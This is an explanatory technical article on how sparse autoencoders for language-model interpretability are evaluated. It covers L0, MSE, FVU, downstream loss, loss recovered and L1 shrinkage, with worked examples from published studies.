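# Evaluating sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction against sparsity

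## What does a reconstruction-versus-sparsity plot show, and why is it used?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, hope that each direction represents one recognisable concept. A reconstruction-versus-sparsity plot has one point for each SAE. The horizontal position is the average number of directions the SAE uses per input, and the vertical position is how much of the original activations the approximation loses.

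A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. Interpreting this vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, which works because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

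If that is right, we should look for more directions than there are neurons. But with more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum. Sparsity, the requirement that each sum use only a few directions, makes the problem solvable.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has M hidden units, called latents, and M is its width. Usually M is much larger than n: Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 up to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

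f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

E is a matrix of encoder weights with M rows and n columns, a is a vector of M encoder biases, and b is a vector of n numbers that serves as a common starting point for all activations. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f has one entry per latent, and in a well-trained SAE most of those entries are zero. The decoder then goes back the other way:

x̂ = Df + b

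D has n rows and M columns. Each column is the direction belonging to one latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is just b plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make this quantity small on average over a large set of activations:

||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ||f||₁ is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the latent activations, since none of them is negative. The researcher picks the L1 coefficient λ before training, and a larger λ normally gives a sparser SAE with a worse reconstruction.

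This loss can be lowered without improving either reconstruction or sparsity, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains. Halving every encoder output and doubling every column of D halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every column of D at length one.

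Mean squared error (MSE) is the first term averaged over a test set. The vertical axis can instead show downstream loss, which measures how badly the language model predicts the next token when it runs with x̂ in place of x. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made this swap at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47.

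### Why the axis shows L0 when the training loss has L1

L0 is the number of latents that are non-zero on one input, averaged over many inputs. It is close to what interpretability researchers care about, because explaining a typical activation requires looking at about that many latents.

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. It adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight moves slightly, and small changes rarely affect a count of active latents, so the gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere. For example, if a small adjustment takes a latent from 0.80 to 0.79, the latent is still active and L0 stays the same, but the L1 norm falls by 0.01. The L1 norm keeps falling at the same rate until the latent reaches zero, which is why an L1 penalty can switch latents off completely.

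L1 depends on how large the latent activations are as well as how many are nonzero. Suppose one SAE represents a model activation with two latents, at 6 and 8, and another represents it with ten latents at 1 each. The L1 norms are 14 and 10, so the second SAE gets the smaller penalty, although it uses five times as many latents. An SAE can also lower its L1 penalty by making its latent activations slightly too small without switching any off, a bias known as shrinkage. Researchers therefore report L0, which counts the active latents directly, even when they train with L1 because gradient descent can minimize it.

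In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) got around the obstacle to training on L0 by giving each latent a threshold that its input must exceed before it counts as active. Moving the threshold slightly usually changes nothing on a single input. But over many inputs, a slightly higher threshold turns the latent off slightly more often, so the expected loss has a slope. They estimate this slope from inputs that fall very close to the threshold.

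The L0 value on the axis is an average, and the number of active latents can vary widely between inputs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, plotted the number for each input to one of their SAEs and found that it ranged from one to more than 80.

### Dominance and the frontier

Take four invented SAEs of the same width, trained on the same activations, with MSE in arbitrary units:

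| SAE | L0 | MSE | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B | 50 | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 0.25 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 120 | 0.12 | Yes |

One SAE dominates another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it uses fewer latents and still has a smaller error, so on these two measures there is no reason to prefer C. Neither A nor D dominates the other, since A is six times as sparse but D has less than half the error. The frontier is the set of SAEs that no other SAE in the comparison dominates, here A, B and D. It depends on which SAEs are compared. For example, adding a fifth SAE with an L0 of 45 and an MSE of 0.18 would remove B from the frontier.

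Ranking by MSE alone would put D first, and it would put some useless solutions even higher. For example, an SAE could give each of the n neurons two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. This SAE would have a width of 2n, about n latents active at a time and an error of exactly zero, but its directions would be the original neurons, so it would be no easier to interpret than they are. Ranking by L0 alone also fails, because a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number k of latents on each input, has an L0 of k even before training.

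If we merge the two numbers into one score, such as the MSE plus a penalty for every active latent, which SAE scores best depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.001 per latent, D has the lowest score, with 0.24 against 0.25 for B. At 0.003, B is lowest with 0.35, just ahead of A at 0.36, and at 0.005, A is lowest with 0.40. C is never lowest, because B beats it at any penalty. The measurements don't determine what the penalty should be. For much the same reason, the training losses of two SAEs with different values of λ cannot show which is better.

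Bricken and colleagues looked for a principled way to combine reconstruction and sparsity into a single measure. They tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, hoping that the best decomposition would minimise it. The measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an average L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better than much sparser runs with a higher error.

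Reconstruction and sparsity are plotted on separate axes, and each SAE is one point. Researchers therefore usually train a sweep, which is a series of SAEs that differ only in the setting that controls sparsity. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each type of SAE they were comparing at a range of sparsity levels on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. They fixed the width at about 131,000 latents and drew one curve per type. Comparing whole curves supports conclusions about a training method, rather than about one SAE that happened to turn out well. For instance, the Gated SAE paper reported that its method needed half as many active latents as the standard method to achieve comparable reconstruction.

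Which corner of the plot is best depends on the vertical axis. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) plots L0 on the horizontal axis and MSE on the vertical, so the best corner is the lower left. In papers that plot loss recovered, where higher is better, the best corner is the upper left.

### How the main types of SAE control sparsity

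Many of the names on these plots refer to different answers to one question, which is how to decide which latents are active.

- **ReLU:** the original design, in which an L1 penalty in the loss pushes activations towards zero.
- **Gated:** one part of the encoder decides which latents are on and another sets their size, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first.
- **TopK:** the encoder keeps the k largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed for language models.
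- **BatchTopK:** the same idea applied to a whole batch of inputs, so that k is only the average and some inputs get more latents than others.
- **JumpReLU:** each latent has its own learned threshold, and the loss penalises the number of active latents itself.
- **Matryoshka:** nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the input on their own; in the language-model experiments by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the sparsity itself comes from BatchTopK.

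How a researcher controls a point's L0 on the plot depends on the type of SAE. With TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher can choose an L0 of 32 and get it, or very nearly. With an ordinary ReLU, Gated or JumpReLU SAE, the researcher chooses a sparsity penalty, trains the SAE and then measures the L0 it produced.

### Where the plot came from and why it stuck

The underlying idea comes from neuroscience. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that representing natural images with sparse activity could explain how certain cells in the visual cortex respond. They were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has dimensions. Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* brought the approach to neural network interpretability. Its researchers built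 artificial activations from known features and showed that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover those features.

Two papers then applied the method to real language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues published theirs in September, with an early version of the plot in an appendix. It showed the average number of active latents against the proportion of variance left unexplained. Varying the L1 coefficient gave a smooth curve, without a bend or "knee" that would have suggested a natural number of latents. They took the absence of a knee as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but noted that confirming this would take many more experiments. The lack of a knee is also a practical reason to show a range of L0 values, since the curve doesn't identify one as right.

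Bricken and colleagues followed in October. They said they had found no satisfactory equivalent of the test loss that guides most machine learning, and they relied on several signals, including reading latents by hand. When they also substituted the reconstruction into the model, an SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The Gated SAE paper took its two main metrics, L0 and loss recovered, from their work, and later papers kept that pair or a close variant.

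The plot became standard largely because researchers can't directly measure how well an SAE recovers a language model's true features. On artificial data they can compare the learned directions with the true ones, but nobody has a list of the true features for a language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench* that researchers instead use proxies that need no labels. They say the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity has dominated SAE development, although they consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, likewise treat recovering the true structure as separate from reconstructing well, but still advise researchers to match average sparsity when they compare SAEs.

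The other reason for using the plot is that it takes less work than judging whether latents are interpretable. To place an SAE on the plot, a researcher runs some text through the language model and the SAE, counts the active latents and measures the error. The *Jumping Ahead* evaluation used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens, and needed no human judgement. In the same paper, five people rated 405 latents for interpretability, five from each of 81 SAEs, though a single SAE had about 131,000 latents. Automating this work was also expensive in the early days. Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a large language model to simulate 100,000 latents on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

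## Should the vertical axis show activation error or downstream loss?

Activation error and downstream loss both normally fall as L0 rises, but an SAE can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers also use several versions of each metric, and values from different versions are not directly comparable.

### Activation error: MSE and FVU

Raw MSE depends on how large the activations are. If every activation and every reconstruction doubled in length, the MSE would quadruple even though the SAE was no worse. *normalizing sparse autoencoders*, a LessWrong forum post, plots activation lengths in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2B, and the average length changes from layer to layer. An MSE of 50 could therefore be good at one layer and bad at another. Some code also averages the squared error over the activation's n coordinates instead of summing it, which makes every value n times smaller,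 or 768 times smaller for GPT-2 small.

The usual fix is to divide the MSE by the error of a trivial reconstruction. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean activation, which is the variance of the activations, so the result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and an SAE with an FVU of 1 does no better than predicting the mean. Many papers plot 1 − FVU instead, under the name explained variance or R². FVU also depends on how the activations are preprocessed. Gao and colleagues shift each activation so that its coordinates average zero and rescale it to length one before computing errors, so their values are not comparable with an FVU computed on the original activations.

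There are also two common formulas for FVU. Call the test activations x₁ to x_N, their reconstructions x̂₁ to x̂_N, and the mean activation μ. One formula is a ratio of averages (the two factors of 1/N cancel):

FVU_A = Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − μ‖²

The other is an average of ratios, with one ratio per activation:

FVU_B = (1/N) Σ (‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ − μ‖²)

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out in an online discussion that SAEBench and the SAELens library used the average of ratios. He preferred the ratio of averages, which matches the standard statistical definition.

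To see how they can disagree, take two activations from a large test set. One has a squared distance of 100 from the mean of the whole set, and the other has a squared distance of 4. Two invented SAEs reconstruct them with these squared errors:

| SAE | Error on the far activation | Error on the near activation | FVU_A | FVU_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 12/104 = 0.115 | (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.300 |
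| Q | 20 | 0.4 | 20.4/104 = 0.196 | (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.150 |

P is better on the ratio of averages and Q is better on the average of ratios. (The mean has to come from a larger set for this to happen. Two activations on their own are always equally far from their midpoint, and then the formulas agree.)

The ratio of averages gives most weight to activations far from the mean, and a few of these can be extreme. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports that at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of each text has a length of around 3,000. One such activation adds roughly 9 million to the denominator, as much as 900 activations at a distance of 100 from the mean. An SAE that reconstructs the first position well can therefore get a low FVU_A even if it does poorly elsewhere. The average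 of ratios counts every activation equally, but an activation very close to μ has a tiny denominator, so a small error on it can dominate the average.

The choice between activation error and downstream loss may not change many rankings. Heimersheim computed both for a set of SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and found them roughly proportional within each layer, though the ratio differed between layers. But comparing results across the two measures can mislead. Heimersheim first compared k-means clustering results on one measure with published SAE results on the other, which made the clustering look much stronger than it was.

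He had also forgotten to subtract μ in the denominator, which lowers FVU because activations are further from zero than from their mean. For clustering with 4,096 clusters at layer 4, he logged an explained variance of 80.4% before correcting this and 72.0% afterwards, so the FVU rose from 0.196 to 0.280 with no change in the reconstructions.

### Downstream loss: splicing in the reconstruction

To measure downstream loss, a researcher runs the same test text through the language model twice.

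1. The first run leaves the model alone. The researcher records its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.
2. In the second run, the model computes its activations as usual up to the SAE's layer. There the SAE encodes and decodes each activation, and x̂ replaces x.
3. The later layers run on x̂, with their weights unchanged, and produce new predictions.
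4. The researcher computes the cross-entropy of these predictions on the same tokens.

The second loss minus the first is the excess loss, also called delta loss or delta cross-entropy. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 25% on its own and 20% with the SAE in place. The loss on that token rises from 1.39 to 1.61, an excess of 0.22. Subtracting the original loss is necessary because text is never fully predictable, so the model has a substantial loss even with a perfect reconstruction.

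Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of probabilities. If the original model gives token v the probability p(v), and the model with the SAE gives it q(v), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. For example, suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token turns out to be the right one, the excess loss is zero. The KL divergence is 0.19, because the SAE has moved probability between the other two.

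If the original model's probabilities were exactly right for the test text, the average excess loss would approach the KL divergence over enough tokens. Real models are imperfect, so a bad reconstruction can improve their predictions, by luck or by removing something unhelpful, and make the excess loss negative. KL divergence is always at least zero, and reaches zero only when the predictions with and without the reconstruction are identical.

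### Loss recovered and its baseline

An excess loss of 0.3 doesn't mean much to most readers, so many papers convert it to a percentage. They compare it with the damage from ablating the activation, which means removing the information in it. In zero ablation, a vector of zeros replaces every activation at that site. The Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses this definition:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zero ablation − original loss)

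Loss recovered is 0% for an SAE that always outputs zeros and 100% for a perfect one. Its denominator is the loss with the activations zeroed minus the model's original loss. This is the same for every SAE tested at the same site of the same model on the same text, so ranking those SAEs by loss recovered gives the same order as ranking them by excess loss.

Activation error and downstream loss can rank SAEs in opposite orders when the SAEs are trained at different sites in a model. The appendix of the Gated SAE paper lists results for Gemma-7B, an open-weight Google model with an original loss of 2.5426 on the test text. The results compared here are all for ordinary ReLU SAEs of the same width. The sites are the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and the attention and MLP outputs, which individual components add to that total.

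| Site | L0 | Loss with SAE | Excess loss | Loss with zero ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 18.1 | 3.1847 | 0.6421 | 16.1549 | 95.28% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 17.5 | 3.1947 | 0.6521 | 30.3588 | 97.66% |
| MLP output, layer 6 | 17.1 | 2.6002 | 0.0576 | 2.7764 | 75.36% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 22.6 | 2.5481 | 0.0055 | 2.5566 | 60.79% |

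Excess loss and the percentage of loss left unrecovered rank the two residual-stream SAEs in opposite order. At layer 6, the excess loss is 0.6421 and zero ablation adds 13.6123, so the SAE fails to recover 4.72% of the damage. At layer 13, the excess loss is slightly larger, at 0.6521, but zero ablation adds 27.8162, so the unrecovered share is only 2.34%. Someone reading only the percentages would conclude that the layer 13 SAE had about half the error.

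Zeroing the residual stream at layer 6 or 13 also makes the model predict far worse than guessing uniformly at random, which would give a loss of about 12.5 with Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. An SAE's percentage therefore includes credit for avoiding worse-than-random predictions. If we used the loss from random guessing as the baseline for both layers, the scores would be 93.5% at layer 6 and 93.4% at layer 13, and the higher score would go to the SAE that adds less loss.

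The bottom two rows of the table show the opposite effect. Zeroing the attention output at layer 13 raises the loss by only 0.014, because the model has many other components to rely on. The SAE for that output has less than a hundredth the excess loss of the residual-stream SAE at the same layer, yet its score is 37 percentage points lower.

The other common baseline is mean ablation, which replaces every activation with μ. FVU uses the same baseline, so an SAE that always outputs μ has an FVU of 1 and a loss recovered of 0%. Mean ablation removes the differences between tokens' activations but keeps what they have in common, so it usually disrupts the model less than zeros do. The denominator is then smaller and the same SAE gets a lower score. A paper that reports loss recovered has to state its baseline so that readers can interpret the number.

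The zero baseline failed badly at one site in Gemma-7B, the attention output of layer 27. An ordinary SAE there with an L0 of 9.7 had a loss recovered of 126.97%, because the model's loss was 2.3971 with the SAE and 2.5426 without it. Two other SAEs at that site had an L0 that rounds to zero, so each output almost the same vector for every token, but they still scored above 121%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the text they used was not identical to Gemma's pretraining data. On this text, mean ablation at that site lowered the loss, so an SAE could also lower it by discarding information. Activation error would have revealed the problem, since a constant output cannot have an FVU_A below 1.

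### Expressing the damage as lost compute

Gao and colleagues proposed another way to make excess loss easier to interpret, by calculating how much less pretraining would have produced an equally bad model. Language models' loss falls predictably with training compute. A researcher who knows that relationship can look up the compute that would normally give the loss measured with the SAE in place, then divide it by the compute used to train the model. For example, if halving the compute raises the loss by 0.05, an excess loss of 0.15 corresponds to three halvings, so the model with the SAE predicts about as well as one trained with an eighth of the compute.

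"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports downstream loss in two ways for its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. Loss recovered was 98.2%, relative to zero ablation. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The percentage is high because zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase.

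The compute figure is more informative about how much of the model's ability an SAE leaves out, but it requires a scaling curve for that model, which outside researchers often lack. It also measures only average loss, and a fully trained model with a damaged layer may fail on different things than a less-trained model with the same loss.

### When activation error predicts downstream loss

If MSE reliably predicted excess loss, it would hardly matter which one a researcher plotted. Gao and colleagues found that it does under fairly narrow conditions. They trained TopK SAEs of different widths with L0 fixed, and both excess loss and KL divergence followed a power law in MSE:

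excess loss ≈ c × MSEᵖ

where c and p are constants fitted to the SAEs. (A power law is a straight line once both axes are logarithmic.) At a fixed L0, then, a wider SAE with a lower MSE also did less damage to the model's predictions, and by a predictable amount.

Another of their experiments suggests that reducing the MSE can itself improve downstream loss. They took trained SAEs and adjusted only the sizes of the active latents to minimise MSE, keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed. This noticeably improved downstream loss for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

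But the power law is different for each type of SAE, so no single formula converts MSE into downstream loss. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than other types with the same MSE. A plot of MSE would therefore understate TopK's advantage over earlier methods in downstream loss.

MSE also stopped tracking downstream loss when Gao and colleagues took an SAE trained to keep k latents and made it keep a different number at test time. MSE continued to improve with slightly more than k latents but became substantially worse with many more. Downstream loss changed much less. The extra latents evidently added errors that were large in activation space but did relatively little harm to the model's predictions.

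A short calculation shows how this is possible. Write the reconstruction as x plus an error δ. For small errors, the change in the language model's loss is approximately

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient, a vector that gives the slope of the loss in each direction of activation space. MSE depends only on the length of δ. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.2 in one direction and 0 in another. An error of length 0.5 in either direction adds 0.25 to the squared error, but it changes the loss by about 0.1 in one case and by nothing, to a first approximation, in the other. If widening an SAE shrinks its errors in all directions by similar proportions, MSE and excess loss will fall together. They come apart when a change to the SAE moves error from directions that matter to the model's predictions into directions that don't, or the reverse.

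MSE can heavily penalize an SAE for poorly reconstructing a direction that hardly matters for next-token prediction. Braun and colleagues found such a direction at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. When they replaced each activation's component along it with the component from another text, at every position except the first, the predictions barely changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading components they tested. An SAE trained on MSE still reconstructed this direction accurately, and it had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it. An SAE trained mainly on the model's predictions had two latents in the same cluster, and at positions after the first its output along this direction had a correlation of only 0.26 with the input.

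### What happens when training targets downstream loss

Braun and colleagues found this direction while testing end-to-end training, which optimises an SAE for the model's predictions directly. They compared three training losses, each with the usual L1 penalty added:

- **Local:** the squared reconstruction error, as in a standard SAE.
- **End-to-end:** the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, and no reconstruction term at all.
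- **End-to-end with downstream reconstruction:** the KL divergence plus the squared error in the activations of all later layers.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both kinds of end-to-end SAE had less than 45% of the excess loss of local SAEs with the same L0, for L0 between 50 and 300. Training the local SAEs on twice as much data or making them wider did not noticeably close the gap. The table shows three SAEs that Braun and colleagues picked because their excess losses were similar. The last column is the average length of the reconstruction relative to the original activation, excluding the first position.

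| Training | L0 | Excess loss | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE does far better than the local SAE on a plot of excess loss, needing only 40% as many latents for the same excess loss, but it does terribly on a plot of MSE. Even if it pointed in exactly the right direction, a reconstruction with 31% of the original activation's length would have a squared error equal to about 48% of the activation's squared length, and the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions also had less accurate directions than the local SAE's. The shrinkage does little harm to the model's output because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component is applied to it.

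This helps if the aim is a sparse set of directions that preserves the model's predictions, but the later layers may reach those predictions in a different way. With the end-to-end SAE in place, activations in every later layer were much further from their original values than with the local SAE. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, while two local SAEs learned similar ones. Braun and colleagues take this to suggest that many different sets of latents can give the same output. A low excess loss therefore doesn't show that the SAE has preserved the model's normal computation.

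Adding the downstream reconstruction term largely fixed this. Errors in the late layers fell to about the level of the local SAE, and the excess loss stayed low. So an SAE can keep the excess loss low and stay close to the model's usual activations, but it may need to be trained on both.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage of training can give much of the benefit of end-to-end training. He trained SAEs on MSE as usual, then switched to a mixture of KL divergence and MSE for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This cut the excess loss by 20–50%. A correction to the SAE's weights using only rank-2 matrices captured more than half of the improvement. Different correction methods gave overlapping gains, so applying a second one added little. Karvonen concluded that SAEs trained on MSE share a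 simple source of error that several methods can remove.

If so, a short fine-tune may remove part of the gap in excess loss between two SAEs, and the original gap would then overstate the difference in what they have learned. The benefit of training on predictions also varies with sparsity. In Karvonen's tests on Gemma 2 2B, training on MSE alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, or slightly better, when k was 160.

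Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence without the MSE term. The downstream loss was virtually the same as with the mixture, but the MSE was significantly worse. A plot of downstream loss alone would not have shown the difference between the two SAEs.

Downstream loss can even improve without any change to the SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept a trained SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it with small additions to its weights. If those additions come only after the SAE's layer, the activations and reconstructions stay the same, and so does the FVU. The loss improves because the model has learned to work with imperfect inputs. Excess loss measured this way depends on both the SAE and the adapted model, so it isn't comparable with a result on the original model.

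### Recent cases where the measures diverge

The measures can also disagree for SAEs that weren't trained on downstream loss. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs throughout Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, the higher L0 made little difference to explained variance but generally gave a better downstream loss. Judged by explained variance alone, the extra 80 active latents would seem almost useless. Two sparsity levels are too few to show the shape of either curve, but the results suggest that explained variance can level off while the model's predictions are still improving.

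They also found that, for the residual stream and MLP outputs, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and then gradually better again. Explained variance remained substantial at nearly every site, so it gave little indication of the damage in layers 2 to 4.

A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, describes a more extreme case. It compares TopK SAEs at the middle layers of two Pythia models, with k set to 8:

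| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.193 | 0.039 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Rise in the model's loss | 66% | 77% |

By FVU, the SAE for the larger model has a fifth of the error, yet it raises the model's loss by a larger percentage. Its FVU is lower because, although its squared error is nearly four times as large, the variance it is divided by is 18 times as large (see the middle rows). Most of that variance lies along a single direction, between 85% and 92% of it judging by the log's figures for how the variance is spread. An SAE that got only this direction right would therefore have an FVU of 0.15 or less. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of x and x̂ and ignores their lengths, was lower for the larger model, consistent with the larger increase in loss.

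The same pattern appeared at all six values of k from 8 to 256, but the evidence that larger models are harder for SAEs is weak. The uncertainty ranges for the two losses at k = 8 overlap, and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. When the author retrained both SAEs at k = 32 on 100 million tokens, the rise in loss fell to 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one, reversing their order. Undertraining therefore explains at least part of the result. However, longer training doesn't change how FVU is calculated, and almost any SAE will look good by that measure on a layer where one direction dominates the variance.

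### What each measure is good for

Activation error is better when a researcher wants to know how much of a layer's contents an SAE captures, including information that rarely affects the next token. It also takes less compute, because the model only has to run as far as the SAE's layer. Raw MSE is enough for comparing SAEs on the same activations. FVU is better for comparisons across layers or models, as long as everyone uses the same formula and no single direction accounts for most of the variance.

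Downstream loss is the better choice when the SAE is supposed to help explain the model's behaviour. In circuit analysis, researchers trace how latents combine to produce an output, and they have to add an "error node" for everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Karvonen notes that this node is often among the largest contributors to the result. An SAE with low MSE can therefore still explain the model poorly, if the small remaining error contains information the model was using.

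Among the downstream measures, excess loss is the safest default because it allows comparisons between layers of the same model and doesn't depend on an ablation. Loss recovered gives a rough sense of scale within one site but shouldn't be used to rank SAEs at different sites. KL divergence is better when the test text differs from the model's training data, because it counts any change in the predictions as an error, even one that lowers the loss. The compute equivalent is the most useful for judging whether an SAE is good enough in absolute terms.

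For most comparisons it makes sense to plot excess loss and report FVU beside it, because a seriously flawed reconstruction can look good on either metric alone. The end-to-end SAEs had low excess loss even though their reconstructions were less than a third as long as the original activations. The Pythia-410M SAE had an FVU of 0.039 but raised the model's loss by 77%.

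## How does changing the L1 coefficient trace the curve?

For SAEs with an L1 penalty, each point on the curve requires a separate training run with a different value of the L1 coefficient λ. Each run takes a lot of compute. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each Gemma-7B SAE for 300,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 1.2 billion activations in total. When training goes well, L0 falls and the error rises as λ increases, as Minegishi and colleagues found on GPT-2 small.

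### What λ does to one latent

Suppose that activation space has only one dimension, so that x is a single positive number, and that the SAE has one latent with direction 1. The reconstruction is then just the latent's activation f, and the training loss is

(x − f)² + λf

Perfect reconstruction, with f = x, doesn't minimise this loss. Lowering f from x by a small amount ε adds only ε² to the squared error but saves λε in penalty, so some reduction always pays. The slope of the loss with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which reaches zero at f = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, that value would be negative, which ReLU doesn't allow, so the best available f is zero. Together the two cases give

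f = max(0, x − λ/2)

With λ = 1, for example, an input of 3 gives a latent activation of 2.5, and an input of 0.4 gives zero. So λ switches off latents that would be below λ/2 and shrinks all the others by λ/2. Only switching latents off makes the SAE sparser. A ReLU encoder can implement the formula exactly with a bias of −λ/2, but this bias sets both the cutoff and the shrinkage, so raising one raises the other.

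### An example with four latents

If several latents have directions of length one at right angles to each other, their squared errors simply add up, and the formula applies to each latent separately. Take an input whose true activations along four such directions are 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.1:

| λ | Latent activations | L0 | Squared error | Best possible error at that L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
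| 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.17 | 1.17 |

The last column keeps the same latents active but gives them their true values, so its only error comes from the latents that are off. The two error columns differ because of shrinkage, which makes each active latent too small by λ/2. This adds L0 × (λ/2)² to the squared error, which is 0.03, 0.5 and 4 in the three rows. The added error grows towards the sparse end of the curve because λ/2 grows faster than the number of active latents falls.

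Choosing λ more carefully would help only partly. Two latents are active for any λ from 0.8 up to 2, and within that range a higher λ raises the error from 0.49 to nearly 2.17 without switching anything off. But even 0.49 is almost three times the best possible error. To switch off the latent at 0.4, λ/2 has to be at least 0.4, and the latents at 3 and 1 then lose 0.4 each. (L0 moves in jumps here because there is only one input. Averaged over many inputs, it changes smoothly with λ.)

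### How much shrinkage costs in practice

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result for a loss that divides the squared error by n, the number of coordinates in the activation. The amount subtracted is then λn/2. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, where n is 512, with λ = 0.002, so each active latent should lose about 0.51. The reconstructions were indeed too short, averaging less than 90% of the original length at every layer except the last.

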